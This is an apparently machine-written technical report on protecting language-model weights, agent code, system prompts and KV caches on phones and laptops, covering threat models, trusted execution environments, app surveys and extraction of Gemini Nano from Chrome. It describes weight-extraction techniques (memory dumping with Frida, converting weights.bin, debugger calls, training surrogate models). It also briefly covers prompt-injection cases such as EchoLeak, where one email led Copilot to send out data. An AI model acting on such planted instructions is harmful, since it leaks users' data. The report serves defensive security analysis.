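# Protecting model weights and agent code on user devices from the operating system and from other parties' software

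## How a model and an agent run on a device someone else controls

A language model consists of a fixed series of arithmetic operations and the numbers used in them. Training produces those numbers, called the model weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model without the owner's involvement. Commercial models used to run almost entirely in data centres. Customers sent text and received text back, while the weights stayed on the provider's servers. Companies now also install models on phones and laptops. Google's Gemini Nano, a model for Android phones, was available on over 140 million devices by April 2026, according to the Android Developers Blog (2026).

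An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to carry out a task, acting through tools such as a calendar, a banking service or the touch screen. Its provider writes the agent code, which consists of the system prompt (standing instructions that precede the user's input), the rules for using each tool, the handling of memory, and the logic that picks the next step. On a phone, the weights and the agent code are on a device the customer owns, and the operating system may come from a company that made neither.

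### Why providers accept the exposure

*SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of attacks on mobile AI and defences against them, gives three reasons for running a model on the phone: personal data stays there, no request has to cross a network, and the feature works without a connection. Another reason is cost. According to *Lever* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), typing assistance and interactive editing call a model so often that a server request for each call becomes expensive.

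Local inference removes the network delay, but a phone's chip is slower than a server's. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* that phones were two to five times slower than a cloud graphics processor at reading a prompt of the same length. Agents have more to gain from local inference than chatbots do. Dong and Jiang (2026) observe in *Building Fully On-Device GUI Agents with Mobile NPUs* that a cloud agent incurs the network delay at every step of a task and sends the contents of the user's screen to a server each time.

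The provider has to weigh these gains against the harm from theft. A competitor who copies the weights gets a trained model without paying to train it. A thief can also study the stolen model to find ways to attack it. The *SoK* survey describes tools that convert a phone model, which normally only runs forwards, back into a form that supports gradient calculations. An attacker can then compute inputs that make the original model fail. Agent code is also worth protecting, because *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that even a partial leak of an agent's prompts and logic makes prompt injection easier. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in an email or document so that the model treats it as an instruction. A provider that publishes its weights doesn't need to keep them secret, but it may still care that nobody alters them on the device.

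### One prompt, from flash storage to a tool call

Suppose a user asks an agent to switch on the 7:30 alarm, and the whole job runs on the phone.

The model starts as a file in flash storage, which keeps its contents when the power is off. Mobile formats such as LiteRT's .tflite and ExecuTorch's .pte package the weights together with the model's structure, its vocabulary and the shapes of its inputs, so a thief who copies the file gets all of these. Unless the provider has encrypted the file, the weights are in plaintext even before anyone uses the model. The agent's program files are in the same storage.

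Flash storage is too slow to compute from directly. Wang and colleagues timed a OnePlus 12 phone that read Llama-3.1-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, from flash for each pass through the model. Reading took 991 of the 1,084 milliseconds. So the inference engine, the software that executes the model, normally loads the weights once into DRAM, the phone's working memory. If the provider encrypted the file, the engine decrypts it during loading, so either way DRAM holds plaintext weights for as long as the model stays loaded.

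Meanwhile the agent code, also in DRAM, assembles the prompt. Dong and Jiang write one step of a phone agent as

$$a_t = \pi_\theta(q, s_t, h_t)$$

where *q* is the user's task, *s* the current screen, *h* the history of the task so far, *θ* the weights, and *a* the next action. A screen turned into text is long. In their recordings, an existing agent named T3A needed 11,400 tokens (word fragments) on average to request a single action. The agent's standing instructions go into the same prompt, so the system prompt exists as readable text, first in the agent's memory and then in the engine's. These may be separate programs. An app that uses Gemini Nano passes its prompt to AICore, a system service that manages the model for all apps, as Android's *Gemini Nano* documentation describes.

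The engine then runs most of the arithmetic on the neural processing unit (NPU), a block of the chip for fast matrix multiplication. The NPU shares DRAM with the main processor and reads it by direct memory access (DMA), without the processor copying each byte. Its on-chip memory often holds less than 10 MB, so the weights are loaded in slices. The full set stays in DRAM in plaintext because the NPU computes on unencrypted values.

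Inference has two phases. In prefill, the NPU processes the whole prompt in parallel and produces the KV cache, a store of intermediate results for every token so far. In decode, the model generates its answer one token at a time, using the cache to avoid reprocessing earlier text. *Is Your NPU Ready for LLMs?* (2026) explains that the chip's arithmetic speed limits prefill, while memory speed limits decode. With Qwen3-4B, a model of about 4 billion parameters, Dong and Jiang measured 1,473 tokens per second in prefill and 17.9 in decode on a phone's NPU. Each decoded token requires another pass over the weights. A provider therefore cannot decrypt the weights for an instant and then wipe them, because the chip needs them many times a second until the answer is complete.

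The KV cache must also be kept secret. It does not contain the prompt as text, but Abdollahi and colleagues warn that someone who reads it may be able to reconstruct the system prompt. The cache is also large. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* puts it at about 56 KB per token for Qwen3-1.7B at 8-bit precision, so a prompt of T3A's average length would take up roughly 640 MB. To avoid repeating prefill for recurring text, that paper's system saves parts of the cache to flash, where they remain after the conversation ends.

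The model then produces an action. In DroidPrefill, the agent that Dong and Jiang built, the agent code first turns the screen into a short list of possible actions, each with a one-token label. The model selects the label for the alarm, and the agent code looks up the matching button and taps it. The tap changes the screen, the agent code reads the new screen, and the cycle repeats. Other tools require passwords or access keys, which then also sit in memory. The agent's decision logic has to be present throughout the cycle as instructions that the processor can execute.

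### Why the operating system can read all of it

The operating system's kernel stops ordinary apps from reading each other's memory, but this does not protect an app from the kernel.

The kernel is the core of the operating system and manages memory, devices and running programs. Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2022), a guide to the processor design that most phones use, describes four levels of privilege, from EL0 to EL3. In the usual layout, apps run at EL0 and the kernel at EL1. If the device has a hypervisor, which divides one machine into several virtual ones, it runs at EL2. Firmware runs at EL3. Android's *AVF architecture* documentation gives the same arrangement, with the Linux kernel at EL1 and everything that users think of as Android at EL0.

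An app uses virtual memory addresses, which the processor's memory management unit translates into physical ones using tables that also record which accesses are legal. One app cannot reach another app's weights because its tables contain no entries for the memory that holds them. But the kernel writes the tables, so it can add an entry for any memory it manages, including the memory that holds the weights, and read the contents. It can do this without exploiting a bug, because it needs the same power to start programs and allocate memory to them.

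DMA gives the kernel a second route to the engine's memory. A peripheral that uses DMA reads DRAM without going through the processor's memory management unit, and the kernel's drivers set the addresses it reads. A kernel that cannot read the engine's memory directly might therefore still have a device copy it out. For this reason, Android's *Security* documentation extends its rules for private memory to every DMA-capable device and sets extra requirements that chip vendors must meet before they can support such memory.

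A hypervisor can hide memory from the kernel by imposing a second set of translation tables that the kernel cannot change. But it can also read any memory it manages, so a hypervisor under the operating system's control only adds another component that can read that memory.

An attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel, which by Android's estimate has roughly 20 million lines of code, could use these powers. So could the phone's owner, who may install a modified kernel and observe the model as it runs. The *SoK* survey considers an attack on one's own phone considerably more practical than an attack on a stranger's, and someone stealing weights needs only one phone. *Confidential Deep Learning* (VanNostrand, Kyriazis and colleagues, 2019) works on the assumption that theft succeeds if the model is ever unencrypted in memory or storage that the operating system can reach.

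### What ordinary encryption leaves open

Security engineers distinguish data at rest (in storage), data in transit (crossing a network) and data in use (in memory while a program works on it). The alarm request involved only data at rest and in use. The weights and the agent code were in transit earlier, when the phone downloaded them.

| Asset and place | State | Effect of ordinary encryption |
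|---|---|---|
| Weights or agent code on the way from the provider | In transit | Hides them from the network; software on the phone decrypts them on arrival |
| Model file, agent files, saved KV cache in flash | At rest | Hides them until software on the phone obtains the key |
| Weights in DRAM and in the NPU | In use | None, since the arithmetic needs the real values |
| System prompt, agent code and live KV cache in DRAM | In use | None, since the processor and NPU must read them |

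The protection in the first two rows still depends on the last two. A model that works offline needs its decryption key on the phone, and a key that an ordinary program uses passes through memory that the kernel can read. The kernel may not need the key, because it can copy the file after the engine has decrypted it.

Cryptographers have methods for computing on data that stays encrypted. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) puts the overhead of these methods at two to four orders of magnitude. That would slow the 17.9 tokens per second above to one token every five or six seconds at best and one every nine minutes at worst. A simpler option is to keep the secret off the phone. Android's documentation advises developers who combine local and cloud models to leave sensitive system prompts on the server. This works, but the protected part of the product then stops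 working when the phone loses its connection.

### Trusted execution environments, attestation and sealing

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of the device that hardware isolates from the operating system, so that code and data inside stay private while in use. The code runs on the main processor, but the hardware blocks any attempt from outside to read or alter the protected memory. The ordinary operating system, its drivers, any hypervisor it controls and all ordinary apps are outside the TEE, and together they are called the normal world. TrustZone, pKVM and Arm's CCA draw the boundary in different places and rely on software to different degrees. A TEE does not guarantee that the program inside can run, because the normal world usually still allocates processor time and memory and can starve the program or stop it altogether. A TEE also does not prevent the program from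 leaking its own secrets through a flaw in its code.

Attestation gives a provider evidence that a closed environment is real and not an imitation. When the environment starts, trusted hardware or firmware computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the software the environment loads and signs it with a key that traces back to the device's maker. The provider checks the signature, compares the fingerprint with that of the expected program, and confirms that the evidence is fresh rather than replayed. Only then does it send the weights or the key that decrypts them. The evidence identifies the program but does not establish its quality. Forough and colleagues note that the evidence is only as useful as the recipient's ability to interpret it, which includes knowing what the program with that fingerprint does.

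Sealing lets the protected program keep its assets across restarts, since few users would put up with downloading several gigabytes each time the phone boots. The program encrypts the assets and stores them in ordinary flash. It derives the encryption key from a secret that the device reproduces only for that same protected environment, after checking the software in it. Another phone cannot derive the key, and neither can a modified program on the same phone. Android's documentation advises programs to derive separate keys from the sealing secret and then destroy the secret as early as possible, so that an attacker who breaks in later can steal less.

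### How much memory the secret takes up

Eight billion parameters at 8 bits each take up about 8 GB. Google sells the Pixel 11 with 12 GB of memory, and Google Fi's *Samsung Galaxy S26* page also lists 12 GB. The weights alone would fill two thirds of either phone's memory, leaving a third for the KV cache, the agent, the operating system and the user's other apps. Google's specifications list the Pixel 11 Pro with 12 or 16 GB, depending on storage, and the weights would fill half of even the 16 GB version. Storing each parameter in 4 bits reduces the weights to about 4 GB, possibly with some loss of quality.

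The same 8 GB of weights also limits how fast the phone can generate text. *Dynamic Flow, Static Graph* gives a phone's memory bandwidth as about 60 GB per second. If the phone must read all the weights once for every token, it can generate at most seven or eight tokens per second, however fast its NPU is.

Phones are unlikely to gain enough memory to solve the problem soon. Rao (2026), in *Thanks, AI companies*, reports an estimate by the research firm Omdia that memory made up 59% of the component cost of phones under $400 in early 2026, during a worldwide shortage. A TEE for a model of this size therefore has to cover most of the phone's memory, and the NPU must be able to read that memory without the kernel being able to.

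## Writing the threat model: who may try to learn whose assets

A threat model is a written statement of what a system protects, who might attack it, what those attackers can do, and what all parties assume will work. A phone agent's threat model must cover several owners of secrets, because one company's program may spy on another's. Abdollahi and colleagues wrote such a threat model for AgenTEE, a system that runs an agent, a language model and third-party applications on one device for companies that do not trust one another.

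### Five entities and what they own

AgenTEE involves five entities. The model provider trains the model, and the agent provider writes the agent code. Application providers offer services that the agent calls, such as banking or travel booking. The user makes the requests. The device has Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), which lets it run virtual machines called realms, whose memory neither the operating system nor the hypervisor can read. An ordinary operating system such as Android runs beside the realms in the normal world and still controls the screen and the hardware.

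The weights and the agent code are the obvious assets. Application providers also have API keys, database passwords and login tokens to protect, along with the business logic of any service that runs locally. The KV cache belongs to no single party because it combines the agent provider's system prompt, the user's request and whatever an application returned. The threat model should also list user input, although Abdollahi and colleagues' list of attacks covers only the companies' proprietary assets.

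Each entry should record how much of the asset is already public. In *From Pixels To Agents*, a Samsung Research talk, Ozkan and Jeong (2026) propose combining a public base model with confidential adapters, small sets of extra weights that fit the model to a task. Only the adapters are then secret, and a thief already has access to the base model.

Some assets also need protection against changes. Abdollahi and colleagues cite research in which removing a single critical parameter ruined a model's output. They also warn that someone who alters the KV cache can steer the model without changing the visible prompt.

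### Who distrusts whom

In AgenTEE, the three kinds of provider distrust one another and the normal world. Users trust their own device, including its normal world. Everyone trusts the CCA hardware and two pieces of firmware: the Realm Management Monitor, which manages the realms, and the Monitor, which runs at the highest privilege level. These make up the trusted computing base, the parts that must work correctly for the protection to hold.

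A threat model needs to label each component "trusted" or "untrusted" separately for each party. In AgenTEE, for example, the user trusts the phone's kernel with every request, while the model provider treats the same kernel as an attacker.

A threat model can also include attackers inside the protected area. Trusted Firmware-A's *Threat Model for TF-A with Arm CCA support*, which covers open-source firmware for these chips, adds malicious or faulty code in the realm world to its list of attackers. This includes code in a rival provider's realm.

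TrustZone, Arm's older TEE, splits the processor into a normal world and a secure world. Designs that run a model in the secure world differ on whether to trust the other software there. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) treats the other secure-world applications as untrusted. *FlexServe* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system but treats all secure-world components as trusted, which is safe only while no rival can install software there.

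### What each party could gain

The table lists what each party could gain if the phone had only the operating system's ordinary separation between programs. It includes AgenTEE's adversaries, the providers and the normal world, and adds the device owner and a co-tenant (another party's app on the same device).

| Adversary | Weights | Agent code and prompts | Application credentials and business logic | KV cache | User input |
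|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Already owns them | The system prompt, which its engine has to read | Any secret that the agent puts into a prompt | All of it, since its engine creates the cache | Every request that the agent passes on |
| Agent provider | An imitation, trained on the model's answers | Already owns them | Keys that the agent holds for tool calls; the service's rules, inferred from its replies | Other clients' text, if the engine shares cached state | All requests, screen contents and history |
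| Application provider | Little beyond the answers that reach it | Hints from the calls it receives; the prompt itself, if planted text makes the agent reveal it | A rival application's data, through planted text | No direct access, but its replies become part of the cache | Whatever the agent sends with a call |
| Normal world | A complete copy | A complete copy | Keys, tokens and local service code | A complete copy, which may reveal the system prompt | Everything the user types or sees |
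| Co-tenant app | Clues to the model's structure, from shared hardware | Confirmation of a guessed prompt, from response times | Secrets that appear in another client's conversation | Another client's saved state, if the engine checks access badly | Prompts left behind in memory or storage |
| Device owner | A copy to run, sell or study | A copy to imitate, or to plan prompt injection with | Keys that work for the whole service, and ways around its limits | The system prompt, and intermediate results that help with model theft | Nothing new, unless other people use the phone |

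Even with separate realms, the model provider's row still includes the system prompt, because the engine has to read the prompt to answer it, however well the hardware isolates the rest of the agent code. Even with attestation, the agent provider must inspect the engine's code to learn whether it forwards prompts to the model provider.

Memory protection doesn't stop imitation either. The *SoK* survey by Huang and colleagues describes an attack that trained substitute models on input-output pairs collected from Android AI apps. An agent provider can collect such pairs by using the model as intended.

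The best evidence on co-tenants comes from personal computers. Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026), in *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, tested software that people use to run models at home. In all 200 trials, one logged-in client of the engine llama.cpp restored another client's saved conversation. The engine also answered faster when it had already processed the beginning of a prompt for someone else. From response time alone, the researchers could tell cached beginnings from new ones without error, even over the internet. They also recovered old prompts from the engine's memory, and a program running under the same user account could do the same. Android gives each app its own account, so the memory attack transfers less directly to phones. The other two attacks could arise wherever several apps share one engine.

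A TEE would not fix the access flaw. TZ-LLM, for example, runs llama.cpp inside its TEE as trusted code. If such a system served several apps through the flawed interface, one app could read another's conversation even though the hardware was working correctly.

Ibrahim and colleagues also considered a model provider that attacks the device with a malformed model file. They ran more than 12 million automated tests on llama.cpp's file reader in 24 hours and found no crashes.

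An outsider can also manipulate the agent without any software on the phone. Forough and colleagues point to EchoLeak, a 2025 exploit in which one malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot send out sensitive data without any action by the user. A TEE does not stop this kind of attack, because it runs the agent whether or not the agent has been manipulated. AgenTEE's threat model does not list this attacker, so a provider who adopts that model needs to add a row for it.

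### Where the attacker reaches the model

The *SoK* survey sorts attackers by the point at which they touch the model, whoever they are:

- An input-level adversary controls the data that the model receives but leaves the model and the device alone.
- A model-level adversary gets at the stored model file, either to copy it or to alter it.
- An execution-level adversary watches or interferes while the device loads and runs the model.

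Huang and colleagues consider it a strong assumption that an attacker controls the model's input, because users normally decide what the model on their own phone sees. They consider access to the model file often more practical, since an attacker can install the app on their own phone and take it apart. The attacker can also watch the app run on that phone.

The judgement about inputs fits an app that classifies the user's photos better than it fits an agent. An agent reads emails, web pages and tool results that other people wrote, so an outsider can act as an input-level adversary without touching the phone. The survey's section on future agents lists poisoned app content and compromised tool results among the dangers.

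A device owner can take all three positions at once, so "the device is untrusted" is too vague for a threat model. The phrase can refer to at least three attackers with different powers.

### Malware, a rooted phone and a laboratory

The attacker may be malware on an honest owner's phone. Wu and colleagues assume that the kernel is benign at first, that secure boot protects its integrity by checking software signatures at startup, and that an attacker then exploits a bug in the running kernel. They cite 9,756 reported vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel. This attacker usually works remotely and may want the owner's data as well as the weights.

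**An owner may root the phone**, which means obtaining the highest privileges in the operating system. An owner who does this through a kernel bug gains the same technical powers as the malware, but also has unlimited time, can choose every prompt and can keep the phone offline. The owner can instead unlock the bootloader, the program that starts the operating system. Android's documentation explains that this lets the owner replace protected parts of the system, including pKVM, the small hypervisor that hides protected virtual machines from Android. Nobody should then trust pKVM on that phone.

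Unlocking the bootloader wipes the user's data, invalidates the private data of every protected virtual machine, and changes the boot state recorded in the phone's attestation certificate. A remote provider can check that certificate and refuse to send a key to an unlocked phone. Rooting the phone through a kernel bug doesn't change the certificate, because the certificate describes the software that the phone booted and the attack happens afterwards. The hypervisor should still be the one that the vendor signed, though, so its protection can survive.

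**An owner with laboratory tools** can open the phone, probe the memory chips, measure power use and destroy several devices. The Common Criteria protection profile for TEEs, a set of requirements for certifying them, treats such work as preparation for an attack. The attacker may use any equipment and ruin devices to find a vulnerability, but then exploits it by running malicious software on a working device. GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that writes TEE specifications, describes a rating method that scores finding and exploiting a vulnerability separately. A total of 15 points or fewer earns no rating, while 25 to 30 points means that the product resists attackers of "moderate" potential.

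This division suits secrets that differ from phone to phone. A thief who extracts one phone's payment key in a laboratory has to repeat the attack on each victim. Model weights are usually identical on every phone, so the thief may get everything they wanted from the first laboratory attack. A high score based on the difficulty of repeating the attack is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe.

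### Does AgenTEE protect against a malicious user?

AgenTEE's abstract describes platforms that are "potentially controlled by malicious users", but its threat model does not list users among the attackers. The threat model assumes that users trust the normal world, and it excludes physical attacks.

The trust assumption can be reconciled with a malicious owner because it concerns the user's own input, and an owner who roots the phone acts through the normal world, which the providers already distrust. An honest owner whose phone has malware is worse off, because requests enter AgenTEE through an ordinary app in the normal world, where a compromised kernel can read them before they reach a realm. Abdollahi and colleagues put this case out of scope in a footnote.

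The exclusion of physical attacks is harder to justify, because a malicious user has the phone in hand. AgenTEE inherits part of the problem from CCA. *Enabling Realms with the Arm Confidential Compute Architecture* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2023) assumes an attacker "without physical access to the machine". Its main example is a cloud customer who fears flaws in the cloud company's software. It leaves out attacks on the memory chips, such as live probing, because defending against them needs additional hardware. Ozkan and Jeong, however, list encrypted memory among the guarantees of on-device confidential computing. A provider would have to check what a particular phone's chip encrypts, and whether it detects when an attacker restores old memory contents.

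Under its stated assumptions, AgenTEE protects providers from a malicious user who attacks only with software. That may be enough for a model that competitors could train cheaply, but it is a poor fit for one that cost millions of dollars, because a competitor could pay a laboratory to physically open a single phone and extract the weights.

### Comparing four threat models

Systems that split a model between a TEE and an ordinary accelerator assume a different attacker. They disguise the weights before sending them to the accelerator and correct the results inside the TEE. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls its attacker "honest-but-curious", meaning a device owner who lets the protocol run correctly but records everything that leaves the TEE.

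| Work | Attacker | What it protects | What it trusts | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgenTEE | Other providers and the normal world | Weights, agent code and application assets | CCA hardware and firmware | Physical attacks, side channels and broken cryptography; no mention of denial of service |
| TZ-LLM | A curious user or malicious app that compromises the operating system | Weights, KV cache and other intermediate results | TrustZone and NPU hardware, highest-privilege firmware, TEE operating system, NPU driver in the TEE, inference engine | Physical attacks on memory, side channels, cryptographic attacks and denial of service |
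| FlexServe | Malware or another intruder with kernel privileges after a clean boot | Weights, plus input and output | All secure-world components and a small monitor | Physical attacks, side channels and denial of service; cannot protect input and output of normal-world apps |
| Zhou and colleagues | An owner who controls the device but follows the protocol | A fine-tuned model built on a public one | The TEE | Hardware side channels and attacks on speculative execution; no mention of physical attacks or denial of service |

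Side channels are indirect signals such as timing or power use. Wang and colleagues leave out denial of service because stopping a model does not reveal its weights. That makes sense when the goal is secrecy, but a bank whose agent must deliver a fraud warning would need a threat model that includes denial of service.

FlexServe is meant to protect input and output, but it does so only when a secure-world application sends the request. If an ordinary app sends it, a compromised kernel can read or change both, and only the weights and KV cache remain safe. Most agents today are ordinary apps, so a user who reads only the stated goal would overestimate how well their input and output are protected.

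The honest-but-curious owner has wide access. Zhou and colleagues let the attacker see every disguised version of the weights, identify the public model underneath, and query the finished product for a small set of examples, typically less than 1% of the original training data. The attacker does not need the exact weights. A surrogate model, a reconstruction that performs about as well, is enough, and the attacker wins if

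$$\mathrm{Acc}(\text{surrogate}) \geq \mathrm{Acc}(\text{victim}) - \delta$$

where Acc is accuracy on a test set and *δ* is the loss of accuracy that the attacker will accept. This is a better test than asking whether anyone read the weights, because a thief can use a model that is nearly as good.

The honesty assumption is the weak point because an owner who controls the accelerator could return false results and watch how the TEE reacts. TZ-LLM (Wang et al.) includes attacks of this kind in its threat model, where normal-world software tries to trick the protected engine into leaking the model.

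The effect of assuming a passive device owner depends on what a paper sets out to show. Zhou and colleagues present an attack that extracts good surrogate models despite several published defences, and it is more worrying because a passive owner can carry it out. They also propose a new defence, but because they make the same assumption, it is untested against active owners. They do not claim that the defence is secure in general.

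### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer can put these questions to any threat model for a model or agent on a user's device:

- **Who reads each asset in the clear during normal use?** No isolation mechanism hides a system prompt from the engine that processes it.
- **Which device attacker does the author mean?** The answer should name malware, a rooting owner or a laboratory, and state what happens to user input if the kernel is compromised.
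- **Does the hardware's own threat model include that attacker?** A system cannot promise more than its chip unless it adds a defence of its own.
- **What counts as a successful theft, and how many phones must the attacker break?** For shared weights the number is usually one, and a surrogate may do.
- **Does the attacker follow the protocol?** If the author assumes so, something in the design should detect an owner who doesn't.
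- **Who has examined the code inside the boundary?** Forough and colleagues assume that the attested program is the one its owner meant to trust, and somebody has to establish that.
- **Can the owner bring back old data?** Android encrypts a protected virtual machine's storage but does not stop someone from restoring earlier versions of individual blocks. An agent that keeps a spending limit there might accept an outdated one.
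- **What leaves the boundary on purpose?** Tool calls and answers do, and the TEE has no control over them afterwards.
- **Who bears the loss from each excluded attack?** If a model provider excludes laboratory attacks, it should have decided that it can afford to lose the model to one.

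## What software-only protection loses

A provider can try to protect a model without special hardware by encrypting its file, disguising its weights or making it work only inside one app. These measures stop people who have only the app's installation package. They do much less against someone who runs the app on their own phone and can read the working weights in its memory.

### A survey of 46,753 apps

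The main field evidence is several years old. In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps. They took apps that Google Play labelled as trending or new, and recently updated apps from two Chinese stores, 360 Mobile Assistant and Tencent My App. Their tool, ModelXRay, searched each package for machine-learning libraries and model files, then measured each file's entropy, a score from 0 to 8 for how unpredictable its bytes are. Most ordinary model files scored between 3.5 and 7.5, while encrypted files scored very close to 8. The tool counted a file as protected only if it scored at least 7.99.

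Of the 1,468 apps that contained models, 602 (41%) left them in plaintext, so anyone could take the models by downloading the app and unzipping it. On Google Play, 26% of the apps with models encrypted them, compared with 66% on 360 Mobile Assistant. Nearly nine tenths of the apps with models came from Chinese stores, so the overall figure mostly reflects those stores.

Sun and colleagues then tested how well encryption protected the models in 82 apps. They installed the apps on their own devices and used Frida, a widely available tool that inserts code into a running program. The inserted code copied large blocks of memory just before the app released them. Many models were easy to recognise. A TensorFlow Lite file, for example, usually contains the letters TFL2 or TFL3. If the format was unknown, the researchers looked for a block the same size as the encrypted file.

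The researchers got a model to run in only 29 of the 82 apps, partly because many of the others required a local phone number or bank account. They extracted models from 18 of the 29 (62%, although the paper gives 66%). The other 53 apps are not evidence that encryption works, because no model ran in them. Because app developers buy models from the same few suppliers, the 18 extracted models affected 347 of the 866 apps that used encryption, though the researchers did not attack those 347 apps individually.

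Extra layers of encryption made little difference. One loan app encrypted each model, packed the results into an archive and encrypted the archive too. Another app used encrypted JavaScript to decrypt and run its model. Sun and colleagues found the plaintext models in memory in both cases. They contacted 12 vendors whose models had leaked. Five replied, and one said it was waiting for hardware support.

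The models in that test were no larger than 20 MB, and many apps kept the decrypted copy in memory until they released the buffer. A careful developer could wipe a small model sooner, but a language model's weights have to stay in memory until the answer is complete.

### Evidence since 2020

Nobody appears to have repeated the survey in 2025 or 2026 on a comparable sample of apps, so the 41% figure may no longer hold. Later work suggests that theft has become easier to automate. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review of attacks and defences, describes a tool, DeMistify, that reused the models in 1,250 of 1,511 popular apps (83%). DeMistify locates the function through which an app calls its model and generates scripts that call it directly, which can also bypass licence checks. The 83% figure therefore measures how often an outsider can use a model, which is sometimes possible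 without a clean copy of the weights.

The nearest thing to a new census is *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (Agyemang, Asante and colleagues, 2026), which covers Apple's own system models. It found readable weights in 368 (32%) of 1,137 model files and bundles from Apple system software and two devices, and recognised no encryption in any of the file formats. The 32% is not comparable with the 41% from 2020. It counts copies of the same model on several platforms, and the scan looked for particular number formats, so the other 769 items are not necessarily protected. Most of the models do small tasks such as sorting text messages or predicting battery use, so Apple may see little value in hiding them.

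The census also shows why a provider should consider secrecy and integrity separately. Apple seals the part of storage that holds these models and checks the seal when the device starts. An attacker who gains the highest privileges on a running iPhone can read every model there but cannot change one without breaking the seal. Agyemang and colleagues suspended the seal on a jailbroken virtual iPhone and overwrote 16 bytes of one model's weights, which changed its prediction on seven of eight test inputs. They saw no check that detected the change. A restart restored the seal and the original predictions.

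### Gemini Nano in Chrome

Google has offered Gemini Nano in desktop Chrome since 2024, and people have extracted copies and published them. On the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the page *GEMINI NANO EXTRACTED FROM CHROME CANARY VERSION 128.0.6557.0* lists the Windows folder where a test version of Chrome kept the weights, in a file named weights.bin. The page includes a short program for running them in MediaPipe, a Google toolkit. wave-on-discord's *gemini nano extracted from chrome* is another public copy that runs in MediaPipe.

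Google had not encrypted weights.bin at that time. In BoscoTheDog's thread *Oh man*, users shared scripts that opened the file as an ordinary LiteRT model, read the names and sizes of its weight tables, and converted the weights to another format. One user reported that an improved script converted the weights in at most a minute, not counting the time to save the result. The scripts would have failed on an encrypted file.

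Chrome was still installing a file of that name in 2026. In That Privacy Guy's *Google Chrome silently installs a 4 GB AI model on your device*, Alexander Hanff used a macOS system log to reconstruct one installation. On 24 April 2026, Chrome created the folder and put 4 GB of weights in it in less than 15 minutes, for a browser profile that no one had ever used. Engadget's *Chrome downloads a 4GB AI file without user consent, researcher alleges* reports that its writer found the file on another Mac. Android Authority's *Google weighs in on Chrome's weights.bin controversy* (2026) identifies the file as Gemini Nano and quotes Google as saying that users can now remove the model in Chrome's settings.

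It is unclear whether the current file is encrypted. Hanff's log gives file names and times, which are not enough to tell. Google's *Model management in Chrome* (2025), last updated in November 2026, explains how Chrome chooses a larger or smaller version of the model for each computer, downloads it and replaces it with newer versions, but does not mention encryption. Anyone with the file could try to open it with a LiteRT reader, as the Hugging Face users did. If that worked, it would show that the weights are in plaintext, but a failure would not prove that they are encrypted, because Google may have changed the format.

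Encryption would stop some thieves. On the Mac that Hanff examined, the weights file belonged to the user's account, so a program running under that account could ordinarily copy it. If Google encrypted the file, the program would also need the key or access to Chrome's memory, but the computer's owner can inspect that memory. Google gives developers access to the engine that runs Gemini Nano in Chrome (*On-device GenAI in Chrome, Chromebook Plus, and Pixel Watch with LiteRT-LM*), so a thief with plaintext weights would not need to write one.

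### AICore and Core ML encryption

On Android phones, apps use Gemini Nano through AICore and never open the weight file themselves. Android isolates AICore from all other packages except certain system ones, and only a full system update can change the list of exceptions. AICore has no direct internet access and downloads its models through a separate open-source app.

These rules should keep an ordinary malicious app away from the weights. The internet restriction mainly protects users, by making it harder for AICore to send their prompts elsewhere. But the operating system enforces all of these rules, so an attacker who controls its kernel can bypass them.

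Core ML, Apple's framework for running models on its devices, lets app developers encrypt their models. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) traces how this works. The developer's tools compile the model, encrypt it with the AES-128 cipher and upload the key to Apple. When a user first opens the app, the device downloads the key. FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system, handles the download and decryption in code that Apple has made very hard to analyse.

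Pastuszak attached a debugger to the running app, found the function that makes predictions and called it with his own inputs. He could not extract the key or decrypt the model file, but he could use someone else's encrypted model as often as he liked, though only through the app. A thief with such access can also collect the question-and-answer pairs needed to train an imitation.

In this attempt, Core ML encryption therefore held up better than the encryption that Sun and colleagues broke in 2020. A stronger attacker, such as one who has compromised the kernel, remains a problem. Pastuszak did not test that attack, but nothing in his account suggests that FairPlay hides the weights from the kernel while they are in use.

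| Attacker | Gemini Nano in desktop Chrome | Gemini Nano in AICore | App model with Core ML encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone with only the installation package | Gets no weights, because Chrome downloads them later | Gets no weights, because AICore holds them | Gets at most an unreadable file |
| Another ordinary program on the device | Can copy the file, which may or may not be readable | Cannot reach the weights unless it finds a flaw | Gets at most an unreadable file |
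| Owner with a debugger | Can look for the weights in Chrome's memory | Can do the same after rooting the phone | Can run the model on any input |
| Attacker who controls the kernel | Can read the weights in use | Can read the weights in use | Can probably read the weights in use |

### Disguising the weights

Model obfuscation rewrites a model so that it gives the same answers but is harder to understand or extract. The tool ModelObfuscator renames a model's parts, hides its parameters, and adds extra layers and connections that don't affect the result. This makes the model file harder to study, but the tool's developers later found that an attacker could still recover the weights by watching the model run. They built DynaMO in response.

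DynaMO spreads the disguise over pairs of operations. Suppose that one layer multiplies its input *x* by a matrix $W_1$ and the next multiplies the result by $W_2$. The developer picks a random invertible matrix *A* and changes both layers:

$$(W_2A^{-1})(AW_1)x = W_2W_1x$$

The file now contains $AW_1$ and $W_2A^{-1}$, neither of which matches the original weights, but the two layers together give the same answer as before. This example is simplified, because real networks have nonlinear steps between many of their layers, but it shows that a thief who copies both disguised matrices has a working pair without finding *A*. The original weights matter only to someone who wants to study the model or match it to a known one.

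CustomDLCoder goes further and replaces the model file with generated C or C++ code. A thief has no separate model file to look for, but the compiled program still contains the weights and the instructions for using them. Researchers have built decompilers for compiled models, including *NeuroDeX* (2025). Compilation still adds work for the attacker. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* notes that compilers merge layers and change operations in ways that defeat older extraction methods.

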